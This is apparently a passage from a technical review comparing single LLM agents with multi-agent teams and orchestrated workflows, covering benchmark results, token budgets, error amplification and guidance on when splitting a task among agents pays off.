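Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies. A team beat a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these leads disappeared when the baseline combined several attempts. Against baselines with repeated attempts or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies set out to test sceptical claims about teams, so the average doesn't show how often teams help in general.

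Measuring cost per agent can also make a team look cheaper than it is. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, on app-development tasks, tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens, which the user pays for, kept rising as the team grew.

### Which tasks gained from a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents on tasks that require tools and many steps. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each alone and in four kinds of team, usually with three sub-agents:

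- Independent: the agents work separately, and a program joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralised: the agents debate with one another.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also exchange messages.

The first versions of the paper covered 180 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. The current version adds SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, bringing the total to 260. The table gives average success rates and their changes relative to one agent's score.

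| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | +9% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | +2% | −19% |
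| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | −2% | −15% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | −39% | −70% |

The small gains are weak evidence, because choosing the best of four teams after testing favours the teams. The results for software issues and command-line tasks also come from only 20 problems per combination.

The two extremes differ in how usefully the work could be divided among agents. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, all without waiting for one another. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the crafting job was necessary, because the lookup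 was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues say they matched the token budgets, but their other figures don't fit that claim. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Centralised teams succeeded about as often as single agents overall, but had less than a third as many successes per token. The settings allowed a single agent 10 steps, while three sub-agents under an orchestrator could take up to 45 in total.

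The losses therefore still count against the teams, which did worse despite apparently using a larger budget. The gain on financial work is less certain. It is so large that better organisation probably explains some of it, but a fair test would give one agent the same budget as the team.

### How errors grew

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Failure rates differed much less, at 63% of tasks for independent teams, 54% for a centralised team and 53% for one agent.

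Checking still mattered. Agents overlooked information they had already established at a rate of 24.1% in independent teams and 8.3% in centralised ones. A fan-out that merges results without checking them resembles the independent arrangement, which had the lowest average success rate. But more communication wasn't always better. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents affected 12.4% of hybrid runs and 1.8% of centralised ones.

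Kim and colleagues also conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark that they added later. The rule is plausible because a task that one agent usually completes leaves less room for improvement. But Workbench is an exception, and the statistical support is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper's cited result (p = 0.004) shows only that success rates are generally higher on tasks where single agents do well. The term that tests whether extra agents help less as the single agent improves has a p-value of 0.105 once the analysis accounts for correlation between results from the same benchmark.

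### An orchestrator against a plain agent in Lean

*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, compared a single agent with a workflow on 423 problems. Each required a program and a machine-checkable Lean proof that the program meets its specification. The single agent worked in one conversation, searching Lean's library and submitting attempts until one passed. In the final version of the workflow, an orchestrator sent out a sub-agent for up to ten turns, read the record of its work, and then either let it continue or sent another in a new direction. Each system could make up to 50 model calls per problem, including the orchestrator's own.

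The table shows GPT-5.4's results on the hardest set, 62 problems about arithmetic with very large numbers.

| Model calls | Plain agent solved | Tokens per problem | Orchestrator solved | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19.4% | 46,000 | 22.6% | 38,000 |
| 20 | 32.3% | 94,000 | 35.5% | 72,000 |
| 30 | 67.7% | 123,000 | 51.6% | 101,000 |
| 40 | 83.9% | 135,000 | 64.5% | 123,000 |
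| 50 | 87.1% | 139,000 | 72.6% | 141,000 |

With equal numbers of calls, the orchestrator led by two problems at 10 and 20 calls, but the plain agent had the largest lead, 19 points at 40 calls. With equal numbers of tokens, the orchestrator stayed ahead for much longer. Its lead at 94,000 tokens was roughly 15 points, based on interpolation between the rows. The plain agent overtook it near 120,000 tokens and finished 14.5 points ahead. On these problems, the orchestrator would have been the better choice for a small token budget, but not for the full run.

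Over the 423 problems, the plain agent solved 95.0% and the orchestrator 88.2%, using about the same number of tokens. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, their scores were within about two percentage points of each other. Yao treats text as free when the model rereads it, which probably favours the plain agent because its single conversation grows longest. Providers usually charge about a tenth of the normal price for such text.

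Yao's first orchestrator had done much worse, solving 67.8%. Its sub-agents started without the results of earlier sub-agents' library searches, so they repeated many of those searches. They searched 11.5 times per submitted proof, compared with 5.3 for the plain agent in its first ten turns. In a later version, letting new sub-agents inherit an earlier one's whole conversation raised the score from 81.8% to 88.2%. Here, starting with a fresh context deprived sub-agents of knowledge they needed, though it may help an agent that checks someone else's argument.

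Yao attributes the plain agent's final lead to uninterrupted work on one approach. The orchestrator was better at switching between approaches, but each switch could interrupt a promising proof. In small trials, adding a sceptical AI to review the sub-agents' reports made no difference beyond the variation between runs.

### What agents lose by passing messages

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to prefer one agent. Let *C* be everything a single agent can read, *M* the messages that a team's agents write from it, and *Y* the correct answer. If *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another, then:

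```
I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)
```

A summary of a report can't contain more information about a question than the report itself, so one agent that makes perfect use of everything it reads should do at least as well as a team.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts. They used four models without tools and gave every arrangement the same limit on thinking tokens. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team 38.8%. With 10,000, the gap narrowed to 42.6% against 42.3%. Teams led only at 100 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning.

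The single agent's advantage depended on readable material. In a test with Qwen3-30B, a team working step by step clearly beat the single agent when 70% of the tokens in the context were replaced with random ones, but not when irrelevant sentences on the same topic were added. This is some evidence against splitting a job merely because its files contain a lot of irrelevant text. Current models may handle long contexts better than the ones in this study.

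Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a more extreme example. Five agents each received part of the evidence about four candidates and had to agree on the best one. After debating, they were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. In just 6% of cases, every agent mentioned all the evidence that it alone had been given. The model was small, and a schema that required each agent to report every item might have prevented much of the loss.

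The theoretical argument no longer applies when the material exceeds one context window. A single agent then has to work from summaries too, or leave part of the material unread.

### Anthropic's research system and its successors

In June 2025, Anthropic described a research system in which Claude Opus 4 directed sub-agents running Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 90% higher than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. But such systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about 4 times as many, so the system had nearly four times the token budget of the agent it beat. Tran and Kiela note that Anthropic attributed much of the advantage to the extra compute.

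Later measurements of web research show smaller gains. In Kim and colleagues' main test, centralised teams, the arrangement most like Anthropic's, did no better than one agent. With three newer models, centralised teams raised success from 45% to 48% for GPT-5.2, from 36% to 44% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34% to 48% for Gemini 3 Flash. The formula Kim and colleagues had built to choose the best arrangement selected the hybrid team for all three models, but that team was not the best for any of them.

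None of these studies tested a script that a model wrote for the job. Anthropic promises better results than a single pass in its guidance on dynamic workflows, but includes no comparison on the same budget. The closest evidence is its October demonstration, in which the workflow found 66 of 70 planted bugs. The combined results of several single-agent runs would be a fairer baseline than one run. If each run found about 20 bugs, every bug was equally easy to find and the runs were independent, nine runs together would find about 66. Real runs overlap more, so matching the workflow would probably take more than nine.

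### When a workflow is worth using

The clearest sign that a workflow will help is that agents can finish parts of the job without knowing each other's results. For example, each agent can search a few of 200 files for missing permission checks. Finding the cause of one crash usually can't be divided this way because each clue determines where to look next, though separate agents could pursue competing theories.

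If all the material fits comfortably in one context window, splitting it among sub-agents adds messages between them, which can lose information. Anthropic's documentation recommends workflows for tasks too large for one agent's context, or for repeating the same step across many items.

A reliable check that takes little compute helps a team of agents use many attempts, since the team can keep the one that passes. The Lean results show that it also helps a single agent, so such a check is a reason to use more compute on a task, not to split it among agents.

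Anthropic advises against using workflows for everything. Shihipar and Bidasaria recommend them for complex, high-value tasks. They suggest that users first ask whether a regular programming task needs more compute, and they think most don't need "a panel of 5 reviewers". Claude Code's `ultracode` setting, which plans a workflow for every substantial task, makes each request slower even though the sub-agents run in parallel. Even a wasteful workflow could be worthwhile on a job as large as the translation of Bun.

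Anthropic suggests trying the workflow on a small part of the job, such as one directory, to estimate the cost before a large run. The user could also give a single agent the same directory and budget, rerunning it if it finishes early, and compare how many confirmed problems the workflow and the agent each find.
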